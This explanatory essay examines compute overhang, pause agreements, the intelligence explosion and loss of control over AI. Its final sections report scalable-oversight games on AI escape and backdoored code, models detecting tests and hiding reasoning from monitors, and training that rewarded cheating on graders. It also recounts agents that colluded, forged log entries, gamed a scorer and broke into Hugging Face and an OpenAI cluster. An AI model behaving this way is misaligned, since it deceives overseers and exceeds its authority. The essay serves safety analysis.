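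### Altman's chip plans

Less than a year after Altman's post, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. In *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely predicted that he wouldn't get it, but noted that even 1 per cent would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. Lovely argued that making compute cheaper speeds up AI without necessarily adding understanding, and enlarges the overhang that Altman had said he wanted to keep small. In a later comment on the LessWrong copy of the article, Lovely wrote that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

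Keeping chips busy doesn't prevent a sudden change, because their owner can switch them from one program to another. A million chips that make videos today could run a far more capable system tomorrow. This weakens one possible defence of Altman, that chips aren't an overhang if OpenAI fully uses every new data centre as soon as it opens.

Altman's plans point to a flaw in his argument, though they don't prove it wrong, since people can make good arguments and then ignore them. In 2014, it was natural to assume that the stock of chips would grow whatever AI companies did, because people bought chips for games, phones and office work. On that assumption, AI companies could only affect how soon somebody put the chips to use. Today, AI is the main reason for building the largest data centres, and each successful model helps its developer raise money for more of them. So a company that hurries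 to use the existing chips also helps pay for a larger stock.

### Would change be gradual if developers hurried?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They reject the case for speed in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-like to human minds took many generations, but it was quick by evolutionary standards, and other animals had no time to adapt to what followed. The step from farming to industry was faster still. A series of small improvements can therefore add up to a change that the losers experience as sudden.

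They also expect AI to become much more efficient. Even a system that needs a large share of the world's computing power might discover better algorithms and chip designs, and soon there could be a thousand AIs smarter than people and thousands of times faster. As evidence that such efficiency is possible, they note that a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses roughly 100 watts, about as much as a large light bulb.

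That comparison exaggerates the room for improvement in running models, because one data centre runs many copies. If the cluster in the earlier calculation drew 100 megawatts, each of its 700,000 copies would use about 140 watts, or 1,400 with the tenfold loss for slower generation. The gap between machines and people is much wider for learning. A hundred days of training at 100 megawatts takes 240 million kilowatt-hours, nearly 14,000 times what a person uses in twenty years. If someone found a way to teach machines as efficiently as people learn, existing chips could train thousands of models with the energy now used for one. Nobody knows whether that is possible, but human beings are evidence that learning can take far less energy.

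Altman's argument is strongest if the first AGI needs nearly all the available chips just to run. The best reply in *If Anyone Builds It* is that the shortage may instead be in the compute needed to train it. In that case, the developer has a huge cluster to spare as soon as training ends, and hurrying to use every chip in one enormous training run makes this overhang larger.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a rapid series of smarter systems would teach people how to make AI safe. They think many steps in alignment research have to be done in sequence, so adding researchers can't compress ten years' work into one. This is their least certain point. People do learn from working systems, but they learn less from each one if its replacement arrives before they have finished studying it.

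Other critics doubt that an overhang would cause a sudden jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that if extra hardware brings large gains, developers will already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they get close to human-level AI, since it would be strange to leave such an easy improvement until last. A slightly worse system would also arrive slightly earlier and use the same chips, so the final step would be small. A jump would need another sudden change, such as the discovery of one decisive algorithm, and AI Impacts knows of no strong reason to expect that.

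Developers have mostly behaved as this argument predicts, by buying chips as fast as they can. It is still possible that someone will find a single decisive algorithm, without which no earlier system could make good use of the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, so a company with a much better method could try to rent or buy the rest. That would give it at most five to seven times as much compute as those two companies had between them, which is a lot, but far less than the unlimited cheap hardware of the 2014 scenario.

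If the critics are right, however, Altman's argument is weaker too, because developers who already use nearly all the chips they can get have no large surplus to use up by moving faster.

### What happens to chips during a pause?

A pause in AI development would be the clearest case of a growing overhang, because factories could go on making chips while developers stopped training stronger models. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out what this would do. He assumes that installed compute doubles every six months whatever the developers decide, and that capability advances at the speed

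φ(F) × √(xK)

where F is the level of capability, K is installed compute and x is the share of it that goes to making models more capable. The factor φ rises tenfold over the period he studies, because better models help with research. The square root means that four times the compute only doubles the speed.

Without a pause, going from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months. After a one-year pause, the developer has four times the compute, and the same progress takes 11.2 months. After a two-year pause, it takes 6.5 months. A one-year pause therefore delays AI that outperforms top experts by only about five months, and it shortens the time people have to watch these systems improve.

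Anyone who favours a pause has to take that drawback seriously. In Gan's model, though, a pause still lowers the risk of catastrophe, because what researchers learn during it outweighs the danger of the faster finish. Two countries racing at full speed have an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe between them. If both pause for a year and continue their safety research, the chance falls to 27 per cent, and with a two-year pause it falls to 7 per cent.

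These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumption that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI as well. If the other country's program instead carries on to the end, the two-year pause leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe, against 99 per cent for the race. The figure for the underlying danger also comes from the AI Futures Project's contested example, so the comparison between pausing and racing is more informative than the percentages themselves.

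### Why agreements get harder to keep

The growing stock causes another problem when rivals agree to pause, because it shortens the time each has to detect the other cheating. In Gan's example, a follower country is six months behind the leader and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. This source runs out as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

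Suppose both countries agree to pause for three years, but the follower secretly resumes work. If it starts on the first day, it catches up in 12 months. If it waits a year, it has more computing power and needs only 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7. An inspector who looks only at the two countries' best models would see no change during the wait.

Gan then asks whether inspections could still deter cheating. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1 if the other discovers it in time and starts racing too. With p as the chance of discovery, cheating doesn't pay if

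(1 − p) × 3.2 + p × 1 ≤ 2.5

This holds when p is at least 32 per cent. If inspectors make m discoveries a month on average and have w months to make one, the chance of discovery is

p = 1 − e^(−m × w)

so halving the time means doubling the rate of discovery. That costs money, and neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At Gan's assumed cost, this limits them to about one discovery every 18 months, which is enough only if cheating takes at least 6.9 months to succeed. The follower's catch-up time drops below that in month 18.9 of the pause.

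| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8, the end of the period the model covers |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

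The figure of 18.9 months depends on Gan's assumptions and is not a forecast. He says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he also chose the cost of inspections. When he replaces his assumed risks with those from his own simulations, a race becomes so dangerous that the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than start one. The leader's threat to respond to cheating becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

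He also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive victory. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still finishes first. The cheating therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful, for example because the follower can use it to attack or threaten its rival. That seems plausible for military power and less so for commercial advantage. Also, at the level of detection that deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

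Gan's dates are less certain than his general result, which is that a cheat who starts later catches up faster as long as compute keeps growing and capabilities stay frozen. He assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, but the world's stock has recently tripled each year, so the real process might be slower. He also leaves out the possibility that a pause would make investors less eager to buy chips. If the stock stopped growing, the time available to catch a cheat would stop shrinking.

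### Fewer chips or faster AI?

People who fear an overhang can try to use the chips sooner or to have fewer of them. Having fewer chips would help in all the cases that people worry about. There would be less hardware to run a new algorithm on, the end of a training run would free a smaller cluster, and a country that broke a pause would have fewer chips to use.

Using the chips sooner helps only when hardware has accumulated before a better method is found, and only if the stock would have grown about as fast without the rush. The second condition is hard to believe, because AI companies pay for so much of the growth. Developing AI quickly does nothing about the chips left over from training, and it prevents a build-up during a pause only if the pause never happens. The danger of an overhang is therefore a better argument against making computing power cheap and plentiful than for developing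 AI quickly.

The overhang argument doesn't justify making fewer chips by itself, because the same chips also run weather forecasts and medical research. But it does count against one popular compromise, in which developers stop training stronger models while chip production continues. Altman wrote in his post that leading developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. If they did this and chip production didn't slow, they would create the overhang he was worried about.

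## Could computing power feed a runaway loop of AI improving AI?

Better software lets existing chips do more, and AI systems now help to write it. This could create a loop in which AI researchers running on chips find better algorithms, and those algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which find the next improvement sooner.

AI already helps engineers design chips, which creates a hardware loop, but new chips depend on factories and data centres that take years to build. A company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, so most of the debate is about whether software alone could keep the loop going while the number of chips stays the same.

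### From Good's prediction to an equation

The British mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, he reasoned, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Yudkowsky spread the idea in the 2000s. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he treated it as a question about returns, or how much more intelligence a system gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself.

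Good's argument leaves out the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the one before. Computers have helped people design better computers for decades without any explosion, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a feedback loop doesn't have to run away. Economists describe the two opposing effects with a simple growth model:

g = A^(−b) × R^l

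Here A is the level of software, g is its growth rate and R is research effort. The exponent l measures how much progress speeds up when effort increases, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. If l is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 52 per cent faster, because some of the extra work is wasted. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that twice as many workers and machines can always make twice as many goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing.

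Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(l − b). Progress speeds up if l is bigger than b and slows down if it is smaller. With illustrative values of l = 0.6 and b = 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 7 per cent less time than the last. If b is 0.86 instead, each doubling takes about 20 per cent more time, so progress slows even though every improvement still helps with the next.

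*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model with values from the history of AI research. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper uses l = 1.40 and b = 1.01, the averages over three fields of AI, and a first doubling of 4.5 months, roughly today's pace. In the model, progress then becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so what now takes a year would take five weeks.

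Whether progress accelerates depends only on which exponent is bigger, but how fast it accelerates depends on how much bigger it is. Every case in the table starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months.

| l | b | Each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 20% longer | Never | – |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 7% shorter | 5 years | 10 billion-fold |
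| 0.6 | 0.43 | 11% shorter | 3 years | 1 million-fold |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 24% shorter | 17 months | 370-fold |

An l of 1.40 is hard to believe because it means that ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast, whereas duplicated work should keep the gain below tenfold. The third row keeps the same ratio of l to b but sets l at 0.6. The tenfold speed-up then takes twice as long and needs software a million times as good as today's. Nobody knows how much better software can get, but a loop only slightly above the threshold could easily reach that limit before anything dramatic happened.

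The ratio is uncertain too. The central estimates for the three fields run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1, but in two fields the 90 per cent range includes values below it. Ho and Whitfill, who report these figures in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. They estimated research effort by counting the people who publish in a field. Compute also grew rapidly in the years they studied, so some of the gains they attributed to better software may have needed more chips.

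### Fuel and bottleneck

In the simple model, chips are used only to run AI researchers, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. However many ideas they had, the supply of chips would limit how many they could test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other training that didn't end up in a public product.

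How much the queue matters depends on whether research labour can replace experiments. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully and need fewer of them, or their ideas might be worth little until somebody had tested them at scale. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In one common formula, experimental compute K and research labour L combine into research effort F:

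F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, and F can grow without limit while K stays fixed. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and F approaches a ceiling. Starting with K and L both equal to 1, the ceiling is twice the original effort when ρ is −1 and 32 times when ρ is −0.2. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay by Tom Davidson, gives a similar figure for ρ = −0.2, with progress speeding up only about 30-fold even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs. At that speed, a year's progress would still take only about twelve days, so a bottleneck doesn't guarantee slow progress.

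In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what an explosion on a fixed number of chips would require. If σ is above 1, l has to exceed b, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1, l multiplied by the weight of labour has to exceed b. With l = 0.6 and a weight of one half, the product is 0.3, which is too low even for b = 0.5. If σ is below 1, b has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

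They tried to measure σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If the companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, that suggests compute and employees can replace each other. The estimate was 2.58, well above 1.

But frontier models also grew, so an experiment nearly the size of the latest model took far more compute than before. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

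Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, whereas Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI implies about nine times as much. Getting this ratio wrong wouldn't change the result if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could if the ratio drifted over the years.

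The two versions differ in how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers and, if experiments stay the same size, more experiments, so both inputs grow. But if experiments have to grow with the latest model, the gain in experiments disappears, because the company uses the same improvements to train a more powerful model.

Researchers use scaling laws to predict the average error of large training runs from small ones, which is a hopeful sign. But a small test would have understated the value of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because its gains are large at high levels of compute and fairly small at low levels. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson reports that, in general, the algorithms that help most at scale take the most compute to find and check.

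Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and A, the quality of the algorithms. With T = 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. Doubling training compute at that point would increase capability fourfold. In this example, AI researchers could produce much better algorithms that wouldn't increase capability until more chips were available.

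### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic tracks the share of its research and development that AI carries out with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure needs an outside check. According to Chan and colleagues, AI also wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025.

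OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities, and they had to step in on more than half of the system's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. In July, the company reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months.

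AI models have improved at research judgement as well as coding. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025.

But AI can take over much of the work without making progress much faster. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

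The tasks left to people may matter most to whether research keeps accelerating. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go ten times as fast and then stop accelerating. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency gains let each chip do more of the research that AI can already do, but running more copies of a model doesn't help with tasks that the model can't do. Capability gains reduce the share of research that only people can do.

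### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues looked for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1.

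They put the return to research effort at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has directly measured how much each point adds to productivity, so they made a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for software engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with its models. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. A rate of 15 per cent would have required more than a ninefold gain.

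Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In a survey by METR, a research group that measures AI's abilities, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would amount to only about 4 per cent per point.

This is good evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself over the period as a whole, but weaker evidence about the end of the period. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but each of the last 4 points would have raised productivity by 19 per cent, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

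The threshold could also be wrong. The same paper lists an estimate that, counting every stage of development, algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold in the formula lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent from Anthropic's survey but above the 4 per cent from METR's. But OpenAI's rapidly growing use of AI for coding suggests that research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. We can say only that the loop is probably still too weak to sustain itself, and is getting stronger.

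### Would more chips tip the balance?

A single large purchase of chips would speed up progress only temporarily if the loop was already going to fade. In the simple model, ten times as many chips run ten times as many AI researchers, which makes progress four times as fast if l is 0.6. But l and b stay the same, so the loop still fades. With b = 0.86, progress returns to its original pace once software has improved about 200-fold.

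Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion with a different model. He uses the ratio of how much each improvement in AI raises research productivity to how fast further progress gets harder. Like the reproduction number of an epidemic, this ratio has a threshold at 1, above which small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next and below which they die away. In his basic model, more compute speeds up both effects equally, so the ratio doesn't change.

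A chip supply that keeps growing has a much bigger effect. If the supply triples every year and b is 0.86, software in the simple model eventually improves nearly 13-fold a year, compared with about twofold if better software didn't add to the number of AI researchers. Both figures assume that AI does all the research and never has to wait for experiments, so real growth would probably be slower. But even a loop too weak to sustain itself can greatly multiply the effect of new chips.

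Even without growing compute, a weak loop can bring superintelligence sooner. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the ratio never reaches 1, but superintelligence arrives after 74 years instead of 96. In another, the ratio peaks far above 1 and superintelligence arrives after 5 years. He chose the values to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, so the dates are not forecasts.

Burtsev accepts that more chips could also strengthen the loop itself if the extra compute shortened development cycles or let more of AI's ideas survive testing and reach the next model. A successful model also helps to pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop adds to the software loop, so the two together could pass a threshold that software alone would not reach. They left the economic loop out of their calculation for simplicity and because it works more slowly.

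Scarce chips might not stop an already self-sustaining loop. If research labour can replace experiments, halving the number of chips would slow progress by about a third, but progress would keep accelerating. Otherwise, a fixed number of chips would eventually stop the acceleration, though perhaps only after progress had sped up 30-fold. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates give opposite answers on whether labour can replace experiments, so it would be rash to rely on a chip shortage to stop the acceleration.

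A shortage would more reliably slow a weaker loop, which needs new chips to keep its pace. A shortage could also happen without any law on AI, since developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. But holding back one company might not be enough. In Burtsev's model, companies can pass the threshold together even if none would pass it alone. For example, if two companies each have a ratio of 0.7 and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances, their combined ratio is 1.1.

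### Too fast to correct

Optimists assume that harms will appear slowly enough for people to correct them, and a fast loop would leave far less time for that. Suppose a company takes three months to find, understand and fix a flaw. At today's pace, training efficiency doesn't quite double in that time. At ten times the pace, it would double nearly seven times, so the software would be about a hundred times as efficient by the time the fix for the old version was ready.

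The flaw may also have spread by then. An AI system that helps build its successor could pass on a flaw, or even sabotage the new model, before anyone noticed. Chan and colleagues add that people who do less of the research will gradually lose the skills needed to find such problems.

AI doesn't speed up all defences equally. In computer security, it can find weaknesses and repair them at similar speeds. In biology, it could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, deliver and inject each dose of vaccine. A loop that made AI better at designing both could therefore still leave people less safe.

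People might not notice that the loop had started. A process just above Burtsev's threshold looks like ordinary progress at first, and ordinary progress can be very fast if companies buy enough chips. People couldn't distinguish the two from benchmark scores alone. Someone would have to measure whether each improvement was contributing more to the next, using data that companies mostly keep to themselves.

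Delays in development would give people some time. A large training run can take three months or more, and Burtsev finds that such delays limit the acceleration no matter how many chips a company has. If his ratio is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, the extra gains take at least about ten months to double. Companies can avoid part of the delay by improving a model after its main training run instead of starting again.

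The acceleration might also end early because AI helps with only part of the work. If two stages of training each use half the compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, training becomes at most twice as efficient, and further progress then requires improving the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind. They also think the loop is more likely at first to speed up progress in narrow skills, such as programming and mathematics, than in all abilities at once, which would give people more time to prepare for the rest.

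AI could speed up safety research too, and a company might use a mandatory waiting period between generations of AI to do more of it. Without such a rule, competition would make that research harder to make time for as the loop sped up, because the same delay would leave a company further behind.

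## Do people lose control of AI systems as computing power grows?

More computing power could weaken people's control of AI in three ways. Bigger training runs produce models whose work is harder for people to check. More reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, can strengthen aims that nobody intended. More chips also allow so many AI agents to act at once that nobody can follow them all. Each needs separate evidence, because a model can be hard to check without having bad aims, and a thousand agents may together do damage that none could do alone.

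### Can a weaker supervisor check a stronger system?

If more capable models are harder to check, a supervisor's success rate should fall as the gap in ability widens. Researchers can measure this on tasks where they already know the right answer. An early result was encouraging, although it involved a chatbot that wasn't trying to fool anyone. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people an unreliable chatbot to help with difficult tasks. The participants did much better with it than alone, and better than the chatbot did alone.

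In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games, each between a "Houdini" that tries to get past supervision and a "Guard" that tries to stop it. In Mafia, villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them off. In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and decides which one is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape and a monitor tries to contain it, while a third model narrates the story and decides who won.

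Each model got one Elo rating for playing Houdini and another for playing Guard. Engels and colleagues compared these with a rating of the model's general ability, then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above its supervisor. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 91 per cent.

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds across a 400-point gap | Effect of greater general ability |
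|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improved, debaters hardly changed |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides improved, villagers faster |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both sides improved, the side hiding the flaw faster |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Monitors improved, the escaping AI hardly changed |

The low success rates come from the gap in ability between the supervisor and its opponent. In three of the four games, extra ability helped the supervisor more than the opponent, so oversight would get easier if both improved together. The exception was Backdoor Code, where more capable models succeeded more often only because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were harder to spot.

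A developer could try to supervise a much stronger model through a chain of supervisors, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Supervision has to succeed at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If Guards and Houdinis of equal ability win equally often, a Guard 400 points behind wins 9.1 per cent of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points raises the chance at each step to 24 per cent, but the chance of winning both is only 5.8 per cent. The percentages in the table already assume the best number of steps.

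If the game favours Guards by 400 points at equal ability, supervision succeeds 50 per cent of the time with one step, 58 per cent with two and 56 per cent with three. Adding steps therefore helps only when the task already favours the supervisor, and adding too many lowers the success rate.

The games are crude, since an AI that role-plays an escape may be unable to carry one out, and the hidden flaws were often obvious to people. A real supervisor might also get several chances to notice a problem. But it would have to keep succeeding for years, and the best success rate in these games was only slightly above 50%. Engels and colleagues point out that American aircraft safety standards require a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour.

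OpenAI's Jason Kwon told a forum in Seoul that models become "in a lot of ways more controllable" as they become more capable, Bernama (2024) reported. That is plausible in everyday use, because a better model makes fewer mistakes with complicated instructions. But its work can also be harder to check, since a person who can't do the work may not notice subtle errors.

### Does more training strengthen the wrong aims?

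Researchers can check whether reinforcement learning strengthens unintended aims by testing the same model at several points in one training run. If it does, unwanted behaviour should become more common as the run goes on. Comparisons between different models are weaker evidence, because the models differ in many other ways.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that a model's awareness of being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over a training run meant to improve its capabilities.

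A model's skill at recognising tests can hide its bad aims from the people looking for them. Suppose a model breaks the rules 2 per cent of the time when it doesn't realise it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises half of its tests, developers will measure a rate of 1 per cent. If it recognises nine in ten, they will measure 0.2 per cent, making the model look ten times as safe as it is.

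Around half the time, GPT-6 Astra detected that it was being tested, according to Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. It wrote out much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it. Rodriguez says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. This account is second-hand, and the figure of one half isn't comparable with the 20.6 per cent, which came from a different model and different tests.

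*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the same difficulty. OpenAI checks whether its alignment methods work mainly by monitoring a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company tries to reward only the result, never the reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less, because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing any down.

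As models become more capable, they can do more of their planning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. If a model needs ten written steps to plan something, a monitor that reads them has ten chances to notice, but it has none if the model can plan without writing.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) provides some direct evidence of unwanted behaviour, from the company's review of a training run that contributed to an unreleased research model. As training went on, attempts to find hidden files or grading code became more common, as did unauthorised messages between agents. Training rewarded the attempts at cheating, which may have made the model more inclined to cheat in later tests.

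OpenAI found this pattern by looking for behaviour it already knew about in a run it had reason to suspect, so the finding doesn't show how common the problem is. The same amount of training with a better grader might have taught the model to stop and report that a task was impossible. The Decoder reported that METR has asked for independent investigations that could trace misbehaviour to particular training runs.

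Astra is some evidence that training can improve both capability and behaviour. Pachocki says it is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable OpenAI model. But if Astra can often detect when it is being tested, good test results are weaker evidence of good behaviour than they used to be.

Some people expect the problem to get worse for a more general reason. Power helps with almost any goal, so a model that learns to achieve many different goals may learn to seek power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei calls this a vague conceptual argument that people mistake for proof. He objects that it assumes a model relentlessly pursues one narrow goal, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He doesn't think this argument alone shows that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable. But he accepts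 that models develop strange behaviour for many reasons, and that some of it could be persistent and destructive. More capable models also stay coherent for longer, because longer tasks require it, so a bad aim could persist for longer too.

### What happened at Hugging Face

Showing that the number of AI agents matters would require finding a group that did harm a few of them could not have done. The best-documented case is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026.

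OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was meant to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. The report is based on six days that two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent at OpenAI studying what the agents did.

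Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the test answers within hours of starting to communicate. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, because they thought it would also check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The attack at first looked like an attempt to get the answers. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and OpenAI still describes the search for solutions as a main driver.

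The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack was outside their task. One noted that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". A few refused, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. These agents knew they were taking a test, and that led them to spend days trying to fool the scorer. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries that agents made while testing ways to disguise their actions. The reasoning the investigators saw was about deceiving the automated scorer, not people, but a person who relied on those records could still have been misled.

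The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected, but that responding to the incident, which included pausing some training, caused significant costs and delays.

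### Was computing power the cause?

Bad test design partly explains what happened. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and many of those may have been impossible. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before. The scoring gave agents no credit for recognising that a task was impossible and stopping.

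The problem also arose outside hacking tests. In May, an agent with an ordinary spreadsheet task couldn't reach the files it needed and tried to break through the restrictions that kept it offline. OpenAI had again made the task impossible by accident.

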